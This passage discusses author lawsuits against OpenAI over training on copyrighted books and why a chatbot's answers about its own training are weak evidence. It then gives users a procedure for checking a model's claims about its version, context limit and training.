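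Both complaints contain better evidence about the training data. They quote OpenAI's statement that it trained its models on "large, publicly available datasets that include copyrighted works". The Authors Guild also cites OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which lists two collections of books from the internet. The paper puts one of them, Books2, at 55 billion tokens, which the Guild estimates is more than 100,000 books. Alter and colleagues cite a Berkeley study that tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce passages from popular books.

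A third group of authors relied on what ChatGPT could do. In another *First Amended Class Action Complaint* against OpenAI, Chabon, Coates and colleagues (2023) describe asking it to summarise their books, identify themes and imitate their style. For instance, ChatGPT gave six examples of trauma in Chabon's novel *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*. They argue that ChatGPT could produce such analyses only if OpenAI had trained the model on the books themselves.

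This claim is too strong, because a model could learn about a famous novel from reviews and study guides. The Authors Guild partly answers this objection by arguing that ChatGPT's summaries usually contain details that reviews and other public material don't. If the Guild could show this for particular details, or get the model to reproduce long passages that appear nowhere else, that would be much stronger evidence than a "Yes" from the model.

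A chatbot's general admission that it was trained on copyrighted works also adds little, because OpenAI had already acknowledged using them. Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI and other AI companies argue that this is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. A claim that the training data included a particular book could matter more, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence for it.

These complaints contain allegations, not findings by a court. When a company asks for an early dismissal, US judges generally assume the alleged facts are true and consider whether they would support a legal claim. So a case can go ahead without anyone testing whether ChatGPT's answer was reliable. OpenAI's records of its datasets would be much better evidence, and the authors can request them once the two sides begin exchanging documents.

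### A procedure for users

Before acting on a model's answer about itself, a user can take these steps:

1. Find the exact version of the model in the API's response or the app's model menu, and note which company hosts it.
2. For a context limit, look up the model's window in the developer's documentation, then check whether the host or subscription plan sets a lower limit.
3. For a parameter count, use the configuration file if the model is open-weight. If the developer of a closed model has published no figure, write "undisclosed".
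4. For claims about training, look for the developer's technical report or model card, and check each claim separately.
5. If the documentation doesn't settle a context limit, test it. Put an unusual sentence at the start of a text as long as the planned one and ask the model to repeat it. If it fails, the text may have been cut off or the model may have missed the sentence, so try again with a shorter text.
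6. Before accusing a company of a swap, check for announced redirects, compare the output with a trusted copy and ask the company for an explanation.
7. In anything published, cite the document and its date. Quote the chatbot only to show what it wrote, and include the version, the full question and the date.

A model's answer is a useful lead if it names a source the user can check or another model to compare it with. An unusual figure is also worth looking into if the model keeps giving it for itself but not for "a typical AI assistant". The user still needs to find a source for that figure before relying on it.
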